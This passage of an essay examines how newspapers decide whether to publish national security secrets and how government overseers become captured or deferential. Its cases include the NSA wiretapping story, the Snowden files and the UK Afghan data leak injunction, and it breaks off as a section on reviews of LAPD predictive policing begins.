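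Next, the editor weighs the harm that officials predict against the story's value to the public. Officials know more about the harm, but they also have reasons to exaggerate it. Shafer, a journalist, gives an example in *Live and Let Leak*, his review of Rahul Sagar's book on state secrecy. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, told the Supreme Court that publication would deeply harm national security. But in 1989 he wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security from the publication."

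One famous retraction does not show that officials are usually wrong. In *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*, another review of the same book, Posner points out that harm from a disclosure is very hard to prove, because the enemy may already have had the information. An editor can at least ask officials which detail would cause harm and how, since an editor can't check a general warning that lives are at risk or tell from it what to cut.

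If the officials do name a detail, the editor can leave it out. In November 2005 the Washington Post revealed that the CIA was holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons, some of them in Eastern Europe. It did not name the Eastern European countries, because senior American officials had argued that doing so could disrupt counterterrorism work and expose those countries to retaliation. Within days, Human Rights Watch named Poland and Romania. The omission mattered little to American readers, who could argue about secret prisons without knowing where they were, but it would have kept Poles and Romanians from learning that their own countries were involved, which mattered most to them.

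The last decision is when to publish. Newspapers often wait for a few days or weeks so that an agent can escape or an operation can finish. A short delay like this is easy to defend because it has an obvious end. An open-ended delay is riskier, since nothing forces the editor to ask whether the reason for it still holds.

### The wiretapping story

By October 2004, *New York Times* reporters James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had drafted a story about the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping. Senior officials, including the agency's director, Michael Hayden, urged the newspaper not to print it. Shortly before that year's presidential election, Bill Keller, the executive editor, decided to hold the story. The reporters did more work on it, and Keller held it again in December.

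Keller had several reasons. Officials said the story would jeopardize investigations and alert terrorists that the government might be listening. It was only three years since the September 11 attacks, and no editor wanted to help cause another. Officials also assured the newspaper that everyone involved was satisfied the program was legal. Keller later added that, in fairness, candidates need time to answer a damaging story before people vote.

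The case against the delay is stronger. Terrorists already had to assume that the United States might be listening to their calls, because the law had long allowed it with a warrant. The news was that the government was listening without one, which mattered mostly to Americans. They voted in the November 2004 presidential election without knowing this, and the few members of Congress who had been briefed could not tell them.

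The assurance about the law was also misleading, because the dispute that nearly led to resignations at the Justice Department and the FBI had happened only months before. Officials could say that government lawyers had approved the modified program, but an editor who knew about the dispute would hardly have accepted that the program raised no legal questions.

Holding the story for a few weeks to test these claims would have been reasonable. Editors could not check what al-Qaeda suspected, so some deference about harm was hard to avoid. But an outside lawyer could have tested the legal claim by comparing a bare description of the program with the published statute.

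Risen planned to put the story in a book due out in January 2006, which Posner gives as the reason the newspaper finally published. Keller emphasized that the reporters had by then learned more about doubts inside the government. Both probably mattered, but the book set the deadline. In early December 2005 President Bush invited Keller and the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., to the White House and told them they would share the blame if there was another attack. The story appeared on the newspaper's website on December 15 and in print the next day, without some details that officials thought would be useful to terrorists. Lichtblau later wrote that the editors had hurried it online after hearing that the White House had considered asking a court to stop them.

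### The National Security Agency documents

In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists far more documents than anyone could responsibly print. The *Guardian* published the first story on June 5, about a court order for telephone records. A day later the *Washington Post* reported on PRISM, a program for collecting emails and other data from American internet companies.

Snowden had asked the *Post* to publish all 41 slides about PRISM, but the reporter, Barton Gellman, refused to promise that it would. The newspaper asked officials what harm the slides might do and at first printed only four. In August, the newspaper obtained the intelligence agencies' secret 178-page budget and published only summary tables and charts online because the rest had sensitive details throughout. In September, officials asked the *New York Times* and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, not to run a story on how the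 National Security Agency defeated encryption. They said foreign targets might switch to methods that were harder to read. The editors removed some specific facts and published the story anyway.

The *Guardian* was also selective. According to Shafer, its editor, Alan Rusbridger, said it had published only 1% of the 58,000 files it received. Rusbridger told a parliamentary committee that his staff had consulted officials more than 100 times before publishing. The British government still wanted the files destroyed. In July 2013, two government technicians watched in the newspaper's basement as *Guardian* staff smashed the computers that held the files. This achieved little, because there were copies in New York, where a court was unlikely to stop publication.

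Careful selection did not prevent every mistake. In January 2014 the *New York Times* posted a document whose blacked-out text, including the name of an agency employee, was still readable. One outlet's decision to withhold information also did not stop another from publishing it. In May 2014 the Intercept, a news site, reported that the agency was recording nearly every mobile phone call in two countries. It named the Bahamas but withheld the name of the other country because it feared that publishing it could lead to violence. A few days later WikiLeaks said the country was Afghanistan.

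Governments say the leak did enormous harm. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called it the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Parliament that the country's adversaries were delighted. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars to limit the damage and would eventually spend billions. Shafer, who defends the reporting, accepts that it taught terrorists new ways to avoid surveillance. But Michael Rogers, who took over the National Security Agency in 2014, told the *New York Times* that the sky was not falling.

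These estimates mostly concern what Snowden took, which is very different from what newspapers printed. Once a file leaves an agency's control, the agency has to assume that a foreign government may obtain it and replace the methods it describes, even if no newspaper mentions them. The House committee itself said that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with programs affecting individual privacy. Editors are responsible only for the additional harm done by publishing, which no government has estimated separately in public.

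The benefits also varied from story to story. The report on telephone records is the easiest to defend, since an expert board and a federal appeals court later agreed that the program had no proper legal basis. The report that the agency had targeted the phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, is harder to justify. Spying on foreign leaders is a normal task for an intelligence agency, and few Americans needed the story to judge whether their own rights were safe, although German readers had a much better claim to know about the spying.

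### The Afghan data leak

In February 2022 a British defence official accidentally shared a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many had worked with British forces and feared that the Taliban would take revenge. The Ministry of Defence discovered the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook. Journalists soon began asking about it, and the ministry went to court.

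On September 1, 2023, a judge granted a super-injunction, an order that forbids people to reveal even that the order exists. According to the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), it applied "against the world", so it bound anyone who knew about it. The order was originally made for a good reason, since the Taliban might look for the list and kill the people on it if they learned that it existed. A careful editor would probably have held the story for a while without an order.

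The order soon also concealed a program, run by two successive governments, to bring people on the list to Britain. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported the ministry's figures of almost 7,000 Afghans relocated at a cost of around £850 million. Parliament and the public could not debate whether this was too many people, too few or the wrong ones. Voters in the July 2024 general election did not know the program existed.

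Hardly anyone in politics knew either. John Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman, learned of it on December 12, 2023, and officials served him with the injunction at the start of the briefing. He told the House of Commons, in remarks reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that other members of the later Cabinet found out only when they took office. The BBC's *Security committee launches inquiry into Afghan data leak* reports that ministers did not tell Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee until July 2025. For almost two years, therefore, several newspaper reporters knew more than the committee Parliament created to look at secrets, and the injunction stopped them from sharing it.

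Martin Chamberlain, the High Court judge who took over the case, was uneasy from the beginning. In *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown*, he observed that a court making such an order restricts free expression in circumstances "entirely insulated from public scrutiny." He kept the order in place in February 2024 but decided in May that it should end. The Independent quoted his warning that ministers would otherwise be making decisions in a "scrutiny vacuum" that affected many people's lives. He assumed that ministers would do their honest best, but thought that decisions open to scrutiny were likely to be both better and more legitimate.

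The Court of Appeal overruled him on July 26, 2024. It held that circumstances had not materially changed since his earlier decisions, according to ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case* (2025), a note from a law-report publisher. Secrecy would therefore continue until somebody produced new evidence, and the government held most of the evidence. Healey, who had become defence secretary, later commissioned a review by Paul Rimmer, a retired official, who concluded that the list was unlikely to add much to the danger the people on it already faced. Chamberlain lifted the order on July 15, 2025, leaving only a narrower one that protected the list's contents.

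The news organizations were useful even while they could print nothing. Four of them, including the publishers of the *Times* and the *Daily Mail*, opposed the order in court, and security-cleared lawyers known as special advocates argued about the evidence the journalists could not see. Almost nobody else outside the government could challenge the policy. The court challenge was a poor substitute for oversight, however, because the judge was deciding whether to keep a secret and had no power to improve the resettlement program.

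An exception for the parliamentary committee would have helped a great deal. Its members handle secrets routinely, so telling them would have added little risk for the Afghans, and they could have questioned the assessment of the danger much sooner than Rimmer did. Instead, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Press Notice* (2025) records that they had to demand the intelligence assessments after the secrecy ended. The House of Commons Defence Committee took evidence from three of the silenced reporters for its own inquiry. Markson's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026) reports that the inquiry concluded in July 2026 that the leak was "a foreseeable systemic failure".

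### Why editors hold back

No court stopped the *New York Times* in 2004. Its editors deferred to the government voluntarily, and the pressures on them were common ones.

Reporters who cover intelligence depend on officials who can stop answering their calls. They have few other people to ask, so official claims are hard to test. In May 2004 the *New York Times* admitted in a note to readers that some of its reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons had not been rigorous enough. Iraqi exiles had supplied many of the claims, and American officials who wanted to invade had often confirmed them. Some of those officials had got their information from the same exiles, so their confirmation was not independent. In 2015 the *Sunday Times* reported, on the word of unnamed British officials, that Russia and China had decrypted Snowden's files. One of its reporters then told CNN that the newspaper had simply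 published what it believed to be the government's position.

An appeal to patriotism is hardest to resist when a President makes it in person, as Bush did. Editors who give in may later regret it, and so may the President. In April 1961 the *New York Times* toned down a report that the United States was preparing an invasion of Cuba by exiles. The Bay of Pigs invasion was a disaster, and John F. Kennedy later told the paper's managing editor that printing more might have saved him from a colossal mistake.

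Sources have more reason to fear prosecution than editors do. Shafer quotes Sagar's 2013 observation that the government had never prosecuted a reporter, editor or publisher for publishing classified information. In 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose defense secrets, though people disagree about whether he was acting as a publisher. Prosecutors have charged many more sources. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) describes the arrest that October of Ian Brinksman, a contractor accused of passing intelligence reports to a reporter. Even an editor who doesn't expect to go to prison may hesitate to print something that could send a source there.

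Reporting on secret programs is also expensive. A reporter can spend months on one and end up with nothing publishable, and legal fees add to the cost. The British news organizations spent almost two years in litigation over a story they were not allowed to run. A newspaper with little money will tend to prefer subjects it knows it can publish something about.

### Credentials, searches and subpoenas

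The Trump administration has added to these pressures. The Pentagon announced new rules for press credentials in September 2025 and revised them in October. The policy let officials revoke a journalist's pass for lawful reporting, including asking sources questions, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The New York Times v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Nearly the whole Pentagon press corps handed in its badges rather than sign the policy. Even conservative outlets such as Fox News and Newsmax refused, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's restrictive press access policy* (2026).

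The *New York Times* sued, and on March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment. The Pentagon responded by closing a workspace that reporters used and requiring escorts inside the building. Friedman found the new rules unlawful too, writing that the department could not reinstate an unlawful policy "under the guise of taking 'new' action" (Vile, *New York Times v. Department of Defense*, 2026). On July 16 an appeals court voted two to one to let the escort rule stand while it considered the case (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026).

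A press pass let reporters talk to officers and civil servants without the press office listening, though it never gave them access to classified files. Such conversations are one of the few ways reporters can test an official account, and a reporter with an escort loses most of that opportunity. By refusing to sign, competing outlets at least showed that they can act together when the government tries to make them all more deferential.

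Searching a reporter's home is a more serious threat, because one search can expose hundreds of sources. On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, two laptops, a hard drive, a recorder and a watch. They were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor suspected of giving her classified information. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press said the government had never before searched a reporter's home in a national security leak case.

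Natanson had used more than 1,200 confidential sources from over 120 agencies and offices in the previous year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The warrant covered only material related to Perez-Lugones, but the government wanted its own "filter team" to search everything and pass the relevant part to prosecutors. Magistrate Judge William Porter refused in February and said the court would do the search. He compared the plan to putting a fox in charge of the newspaper's henhouse, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). He also criticized prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which greatly restricts searches for journalists' materials, in their warrant application.

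Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's decision on May 4. He noted that perhaps only a handful of documents were relevant, while more than a thousand were not. The government had argued that a judge lacked the expertise to recognize classified material. Trenga answered that the search was for documents on a particular subject, which a judge could identify, and that courts often review classified information.

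The ruling came too late to prevent much of the damage. Natanson stated in a declaration that her sources had gone silent after the seizure and that she had been unable to publish, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises*. Sources deciding whether to call a reporter will probably think more about the search than the ruling.

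Prosecutors can also go to technology companies for journalists' records. In another leak investigation, a judge ordered LinkedIn to hand over records of 18 months of communications by a group of journalists, who worked on nearly 1,000 stories in that time. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously told the judge to narrow the order because it would have exposed every confidential source the journalists had contacted on LinkedIn, but it refused to cancel the order (Kunzelman, 2026, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*). *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026) adds that the case may concern a *New York Times* story about a failed Navy SEAL mission in North Korea, and that one of the story's reporters is fighting a subpoena.

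These rulings mainly protect sources who have nothing to do with the leak under investigation. Neither does much to help someone who reveals a classified program that turns out to be illegal. That is defensible, since the government has a real interest in finding people who leak secrets, but it means the press still depends on people willing to risk prison.

### Who checks the press

Sagar objects that journalists are unelected and unaccountable. As Posner summarizes the objection, they win prizes and attention for revealing secrets and suffer no punishment when a disclosure does more harm than good. They also fear that a leaker they turn away will go to a competitor. The *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* shared a Pulitzer Prize for the Snowden stories in April 2014, long before anyone could have known the full extent of the harm.

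Sagar thinks that the struggle between a government trying to keep secrets and a press trying to print them produces about the best balance available, so he does not want leaks to stop. To improve that balance, he proposes a private organization that would monitor the press and criticize reporters who misuse classified information. The monitor would have trouble judging whether a story had caused harm, because it would need secret evidence that it could see only with the government's permission. The public would then be unable to check the monitor's judgments, as it is with other overseers.

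Shafer replies that the press has been conscientious. He cites a Reuters report that internal government reviews found only limited damage from Chelsea Manning's leak of diplomatic cables, despite the alarm at the time. Competition between outlets also prevents any single editor from suppressing a story permanently. But it encourages publication whether or not publication is wise. It ended Keller's unjustified delay in 2005, and in 2014 it probably helped to undo the Intercept's decision to protect people in Afghanistan.

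Open correction is a better reply to Sagar, at least for errors of fact. The *Post*'s first story on PRISM said that the National Security Agency was tapping directly into the central servers of nine internet companies, and that the companies took part knowingly. The companies denied this, and other journalists questioned it. Within about a day the newspaper had dropped the word "knowingly" and added a document that suggested a less direct arrangement. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained that the government sent the companies identifiers such as email addresses, and the companies had to hand over the matching messages. A similar error in a classified report might have survived for decades, because few people could have read and challenged it.

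A correction cannot undo some mistakes, such as naming an agent. Readers also cannot correct a decision to withhold something if they do not know about it. Editors could help by stating, when they publish, what the government asked for, what they left out and how long they waited. The *New York Times* did some of this in December 2005, when it told readers that it had omitted certain details and delayed the story for a year. It did not say that it had a draft before the 2004 presidential election. Byron Calame, the newspaper's public editor, who investigated readers' complaints, got Keller to confirm this in August 2006. The *Times* abolished the post of public editor in 2017.

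## Telling capture and deference from sound judgement

When an overseer examines a secret program and reports nothing wrong, the public cannot tell from that finding alone whether the overseer is right. The agency may have captured the overseer, who now serves its interests, or withheld important records. The overseer may also have deferred to the agency, accepting its judgement without testing it.

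Dianne Feinstein's record shows how hard it is to tell capture or deference from sound judgement. As chair of the Senate intelligence committee in 2013, she defended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, which could suggest that the agency had captured her. In the same period she was fighting the CIA over her committee's study of its interrogation program, which a captured legislator would have been unlikely to do. She may have deferred to the NSA but not the CIA, or she may have studied both programs carefully and reached different conclusions.

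The right remedy depends on why oversight failed. Better access to records will not help if the overseer doesn't want to find anything, and replacing an honest overseer who never saw the records leaves the successor with the same problem.

### Why overseers stop asking

People who have worked in an agency often share its view of what is dangerous and what is normal. The Church Committee found a clear case in the Justice Department's Internal Security Division, which was supposed to supervise the FBI's domestic intelligence work. The division's top two officials, who ran it from 1959 to 1970 under five Attorneys General, had come from the FBI. In 1964 the division told the FBI there was insufficient evidence that a group the Bureau was investigating had broken any law, but the FBI continued the investigation. Two years later an FBI official suggested it would be in the Bureau's interest "to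 put the Department on record again", and the department approved the investigation, although the group had not changed significantly.

An overseer with no such sympathies may still depend on the agency for information. COINTELPRO, the FBI's program to disrupt domestic political groups, became public in 1971, but the Justice Department did not investigate it until 1974. Its investigators agreed to work from the FBI's summaries instead of reading the files. Overseers who rely on testimony face the same problem. In 2007, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales testified to Congress about NSA surveillance. HuffPost reported that the Justice Department's inspector general concluded he had not intended to mislead anyone, but that his answers had misled people who did not already know about the program.

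Access can also make overseers grateful, or at least careful not to lose it. Bellaby (2019) argues in *Too Many Secrets?* that politicians given access to an agency's secrets lose the public scrutiny that was supposed to keep them honest, and spend their time with insiders who share a security mentality. Sinnar describes a more calculated version. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board advises agencies before they make a decision, it sees more than it would afterwards, but it has to be less willing to publicize disagreements.

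Fear of being blamed for an attack makes legislators cautious about stopping programs. *National Security and Double Government* (Glennon, 2014) describes an "if only" argument that no member of Congress wants to face, that an attack would not have happened if only the member had let some program continue. A legislator who approves an abusive program may never hear of it again. Fear of blame for abuses gives officials a reason not to find out about them. The Church Committee noted a "reluctance to know" among the FBI's superiors. In 1972 the Attorney General said he did not know whether the FBI had guidelines for domestic intelligence, and he was unaware of its manual of instructions.

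Party loyalty is the easiest of these pressures to detect, because its effects should shift when the other party wins the presidency. If members go easy on an agency only while their own party holds the White House, they are probably protecting the President. The Senate committee accepted the collection of telephone records under both Bush and Obama, and under chairs from both parties, so loyalty to a President cannot be the main explanation there.

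### How a civil rights office drifted

An overseer can also come to do the agency's work without anyone deciding that it should. Sinnar's main example is the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties at the Department of Homeland Security, which investigates complaints and meets communities affected by counterterrorism policy. In 2010 it began briefing some of those communities on terrorist recruitment. A year later the Obama administration adopted a national strategy for "countering violent extremism", and the office took on a large role in it. It even claimed credit for a publicity campaign in Pakistan that used music videos and an online drama. Its newsletters from September 2010 to November 2014 mention outreach on extremism only to Muslim communities.

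The office's first head, Daniel Sutherland, believed in this work and later led similar efforts at the National Counterterrorism Center. Another manager, David Gersten, went on to run the department's programs against extremism. The work also gave a weak office something its superiors valued. Up to 2013, its officials testified at eight congressional hearings, four of which were about engaging communities to prevent terrorism.

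At one of these, in 2010, Representative Jane Harman asked how such outreach had prevented attacks. Margo Schlanger, then head of the office, answered that it was a civil rights office and did not develop sources and leads. "This is not just a feel-good exercise," Harman replied. "This is an exercise in protecting America." Harman had earlier challenged President Bush over his restricted briefings on wiretapping, so even a legislator who has challenged the executive can push a rights office toward security.

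Schlanger tried to limit the drift. She opened the office's regional meetings to Latino and East Asian communities, and the office sometimes agreed to keep law enforcement agencies out. She later wrote that such offices face "collegial" and "careerist" pressures, because staff adopt their colleagues' outlook and may want their next job elsewhere in the agency. In December 2014, 27 civil rights and religious groups wrote to federal officials to object to programs of this kind. Distrust like this is especially damaging to an office that relies on complaints, because people who no longer trust it may stop complaining, and the drop could look like an improvement.

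Sinnar thinks outside reviewers resist drift better than inside advisers. An inspector general's staff do not sit in the agency's planning meetings, and their next jobs may well be outside government. Inside advisers can fix a problem before a program starts but can rarely make an agency give up a policy it wants. A reviewer who can go to Congress and the public has a better chance.

### Glennon's double government

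Michael Glennon, a law professor and former legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thinks deference is built into American government. To explain why President Obama had kept so many of Bush's security policies, he borrowed the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot's distinction between the "dignified" parts of the British constitution, which impress the public, and the "efficient" parts, which govern. In Glennon's account, Congress, the courts and even the President have become largely dignified, while several hundred senior military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement officials make the real decisions. He calls them Trumanites, after Harry Truman, who created the agencies many of them run. In an interview with Tufts Now (2014), he said that all three branches defer to this network.

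He argues that the officials prevail because they stay longer and know more, and he does not claim that there is a conspiracy. In 2004 the Defense Department and related agencies had 668,000 civilian employees, of whom 247 were political appointees. Members of Congress have to vote on medical taxes and the climate as well as on wars. Security officials draft bills for them, lobby them, and wait outside the chamber during debates to supply arguments and data.

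Judges are in a similar position. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs' fear of interception was "too speculative". Glennon points out that some of the activities the Court called speculative were going on when it ruled. A more recent Lawfare essay argued that courts still defer to security and law enforcement agencies while demanding clearer legal authority from other agencies.

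Glennon's figures for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court are less convincing. In 2012 the government made 1,789 requests for electronic surveillance and withdrew one, and the court approved all the others. He concludes that the court barely pretended to review them, but government lawyers may drop or repair weak applications before a judge rules. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of cases over three months. An attentive judge can still approve an application that misstates the facts, as happened with Carter Page, but the problem then is the information the judge was given, which needs a different remedy from deference.

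The theory is also hard to test if defeats for the security officials support it as well as victories do. The Supreme Court ruled for detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and Glennon answers that enough apparent counterexamples exist "to preserve the façade". The results of those rulings give him a better answer, since fewer than 4% of releases from Guantánamo by 2010 had followed a judge's order.

*Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (Ingber, 2018) argues that officials resist one another as well as the White House, rather than uniting against an isolated President. Their reasons include legal doubts, professional standards and inertia. Much of their authority comes from Congress, the courts or earlier presidents, and superiors and rival offices limit what they can do with it. Ingber therefore concludes that the bureaucracy is "neither all-powerful nor unaccountable." Ingber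 also warns that internal checks draw their strength from Congress and the courts and cannot survive without them, so on this view an inspector general cannot make up for an inattentive Congress.

Reviewers of the book version had related doubts. In *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, Bob finds it hard to say who belongs to which side, since top Bush officials pushed CIA analysts for evidence to justify invading Iraq. If presidents are a large part of the problem, strengthening them against the bureaucracy would make things worse. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls the theory "only partly correct" and notes that the White House had led recent policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba.

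President Trump's second term is the strongest evidence against Glennon's claim that presidential control is nominal. On its third day, the White House told 160 career officials on loan to the National Security Council to clear their desks, according to Curlee's *The Purge* (2026). Curlee, who lost a senior job there in April 2025, reports that by June the council had fewer than 50 policy experts. Trump also dismissed the director of the NSA. Glennon later said, in the Cato Institute's *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony*, that the appearance of harmony between elected officials and the security bureaucracy had collapsed in the Trump years.

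His criticism of Congress holds up better. The purge weakened the officials he worried about, but legislators gained nothing from it. Curlee notes that the administration did not notify Congress before the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

### Who knew, and for how long

If overseers fail mainly because agencies hide things from them, abuses should become public soon after an overseer hears of them. Five known cases allow a rough check. The FBI case in the table is COINTELPRO, which began in 1956, according to a Church Committee passage quoted in Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*. The case for national security letters is the false emergency letters that the FBI sent to telephone companies.

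| Program | Began | First overseer knew | Public learned | Public's source | Start to overseer | Overseer to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI domestic counterintelligence | 1956 | 1958 (Attorney General, in part) | March 1971 | Burglars who mailed FBI files to newspapers | 2 years | 13 years |
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | October 2001 (four members of Congress) | December 2005 | *New York Times* | 3 weeks | 4 years 2 months |
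| CIA detention | March 2002 | September 2002 (committee leaders) | November 2005 | *Washington Post* | 5 months | 3 years 2 months |
| Bulk telephone records | October 2001 | October 2001 at the earliest (four members of Congress) | June 2013 | Edward Snowden, through the *Guardian* | 3 weeks or more | Up to 11 years 7 months |
| National security letters | March 2003 | 2006 (inspector general) | March 2007 | Inspector general | About 3 years | About a year |

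Several dates are debatable. In 1958 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told the Attorney General about only part of the operation against the Communist Party, and the Attorney General, as the FBI's superior, was hardly an independent overseer. Bulk collection of telephone records began under the same presidential orders as the wiretapping, and the ACLU's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016) lists such records among the subjects of the inspectors general's review. But the inspectors general could not discuss them in the unclassified version, so it does not show what members of Congress heard about them in October 2001.

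The public also learned of some programs in stages. In December 2002 the *Washington Post* described harsh treatment of CIA captives overseas, three years before it revealed the network of secret prisons. *USA Today* reported the telephone collection in May 2006, though it later said it could not confirm the role of two of the companies. Using those earlier dates would reduce the figures in the last column to about four months for CIA detention and four and a half years for the telephone records.

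Based on the dates in the table, the median program ran for a little over four years before the public learned of it. In four of the five cases, somebody with a duty to supervise the program may have known of it for more than 85% of that time. The main problem in these cases therefore arose after the briefing. Either officials had told too few people or told them too little, or the people they told approved. The dates are not enough to establish which explanation is right. Some members defended the programs even after they became public.

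National security letters are the exception. The inspector general took about three years to find the abuse because nobody had told him about it, but the public knew within about a year of his finding it. He found it in the FBI's own files and had a way to publish it. In the other four cases, the public had to rely on reporters, a leaker or burglars. The Church Committee saw the same pattern in the domestic programs it examined, many of which ended only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

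This table cannot measure how well oversight works because it includes only abuses that became public. Suppose agencies abused 100 secret programs, overseers quietly stopped 95, and leaks exposed the other five. The table would have five rows, just as it would if overseers had stopped none and leaks had exposed only five. The delays are uncertain for a similar reason. A program still secret after twenty years has a longer delay than any in the table, but the table cannot include it until it becomes public.

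A legislature could reduce this problem by choosing a random sample of the programs its committees reviewed, say, ten years earlier, and asking independent historians to examine the files. The historians could publish how often the overseers had noticed a problem and whether the agency had fixed it, without naming the programs. A random sample would include unpublicized successes as well as failures that never leaked.

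### Signs a reader can check

Until someone does that, outsiders have to judge an overseer by what they can see of its work.

The number of inquiries an overseer starts itself can help distinguish capture from sound judgement. An overseer that only follows newspaper stories is probably not looking hard. But some valuable inquiries, such as Glenn Fine's review of national security letters, begin with an order from Congress, and the drifting civil rights office started many inquiries itself. The subjects an overseer chooses are therefore at least as revealing as the number, especially if some are unwelcome to the agency.

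Direct access to data is a better sign of independent oversight than a long list of briefings, because the agency cannot choose every answer in advance. But access achieves little if nobody has the time or skill to use it. An overseer could show that it uses its access by publishing how many searches its staff ran and how many records they picked for themselves. If an overseer complains publicly about its access, the agency has probably shut it out but not captured it. Joseph Cuffari's letter about the Department of Homeland Security is an example.

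Published dissents show that members of an oversight body have argued about the evidence. They mean less when votes follow party lines, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's did in 2023, because party loyalty could explain the split. A dissent is stronger evidence of independent judgement when a member breaks with a President of their own party. Unanimity can reflect either deference or real agreement. The same board was unanimous about the core of the Section 702 program in July 2014, but its members had split over telephone records six months earlier, so their agreement was probably genuine.

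If an agency carries out most of an overseer's recommendations, it may be taking the overseer seriously, or the overseer may be asking for very little or for changes the agency already plans to make. A record of 100% over many years should make readers suspicious. A better test is whether the overseer made recommendations that would cost the agency money, end a practice it values or limit its powers, and what became of them.

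Later disclosures are the most direct test of an overseer's all-clear, though they may come a decade afterwards. They show that the overseer missed a problem only if it could have been found at the time. The improper FBI searches under Section 702 that a court later described took place mainly in 2020 and early 2021, so the privacy board could not have found them in its 2014 review. By contrast, the legal opinions on warrantless wiretapping were flawed from the start.

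Staff careers are often public too. Glennon quotes a *Washington Post* report that many House intelligence committee staff used to work for the agencies they oversee. This may make them sympathetic to those agencies, but it also helps them know where an agency keeps its embarrassing files. William Broe, a career CIA officer, raised concerns about Operation Chaos as the agency's inspector general in 1972. Where staff go next is probably a better guide to capture, since people who hope for a job at an agency have more reason to please it than people who have left. But a few such moves prove little, because few employers need this expertise.

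### Remedies and their side effects

Rotating committee members weakens friendships and gratitude, but it also increases officials' advantage in experience, which is the core of Glennon's complaint. The Senate abandoned its eight-year limit for that reason. Staggered terms are a reasonable compromise. If members served eight years and a few left each year, the average member would have about four years' experience. Permanent staff could preserve the committee's knowledge, provided that they cannot move directly to an agency they have overseen. A ban on such moves would deter some good applicants, so it should be short and apply only to those agencies.

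An opposition chair can help counter party loyalty but does little about the other pressures, because both parties fear blame for an attack and both have members who trust the agencies. The chair also needs the power to call witnesses and hire staff, which would have given John D. Rockefeller IV more options when he doubted the wiretapping program. If an opposition chair found nothing wrong, that would also be more reassuring, as it would be from any known critic.

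Adversarial review means assigning someone to argue against the agency. Sinnar notes that the surveillance court approved the collection of telephone records without hearing from an opponent. In 2015 Congress created a panel of outside lawyers who can argue before the court, mainly on new or significant legal questions. The panel is a good remedy for deference on legal questions, but it does much less to catch false facts in a routine application, because the outside lawyer may never see the case or may see only the file the agency prepared. Someone also has to test the underlying records. A committee could use the same method at little expense by asking one cleared lawyer on its staff to write the best case against each new program.

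Bellaby would go further and give decisions about intelligence secrecy to a body of experts and representatives from society, independent of the politicians. The agency would have to persuade this body to let it keep a secret, whereas outsiders now usually have to argue for its release. This change is a good idea because the agency could no longer keep a secret by saying nothing. But the body's members would enter the same closed circle as the politicians and face many of the same pressures.

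Several overseers with overlapping powers offer some protection if an agency captures one or shuts it out, provided that they have independent sources and owe their jobs to different people. But answering them all takes up the agency's time, and governments tend to respond by appointing a coordinator, which can undo the benefit. In 1949 President Truman set up a committee, chaired by the FBI's director, to supervise domestic intelligence across the FBI and the military. According to the Church Committee, this arrangement apparently increased the director's power in practice.

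## What overseers have found out about AI enforcement

Only a few overseers have measured how well an AI enforcement system works, and most of them were inspectors general who could compare the output officers received from the system with what they then found. Reporters have exposed many more systems, but they have rarely had the records to tell how often those systems were wrong.

### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

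The Los Angeles Police Department used two programs to decide, from past records, where officers should go and whom they should watch. PredPol, a commercial product, used the type, place and time of earlier crimes to predict where more would occur, and marked those areas on a map in boxes 500 feet on each side. Operation LASER, which began in 2011, also picked out individuals. It gave people five points each for things like gang membership, being on parole or probation, or an arrest with a handgun, and one point for each recent encounter with the police. Officers received bulletins about the highest scorers and were supposed to seek them out. The resulting encounters could add points, so a score could rise without any new crime.

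Neither program was classified, but residents knew little about them until campaigners, chiefly the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, sued for records. In 2018 the civilian board that runs the department asked its inspector general, Mark Smith, to review both. His office could examine the department's files and data.

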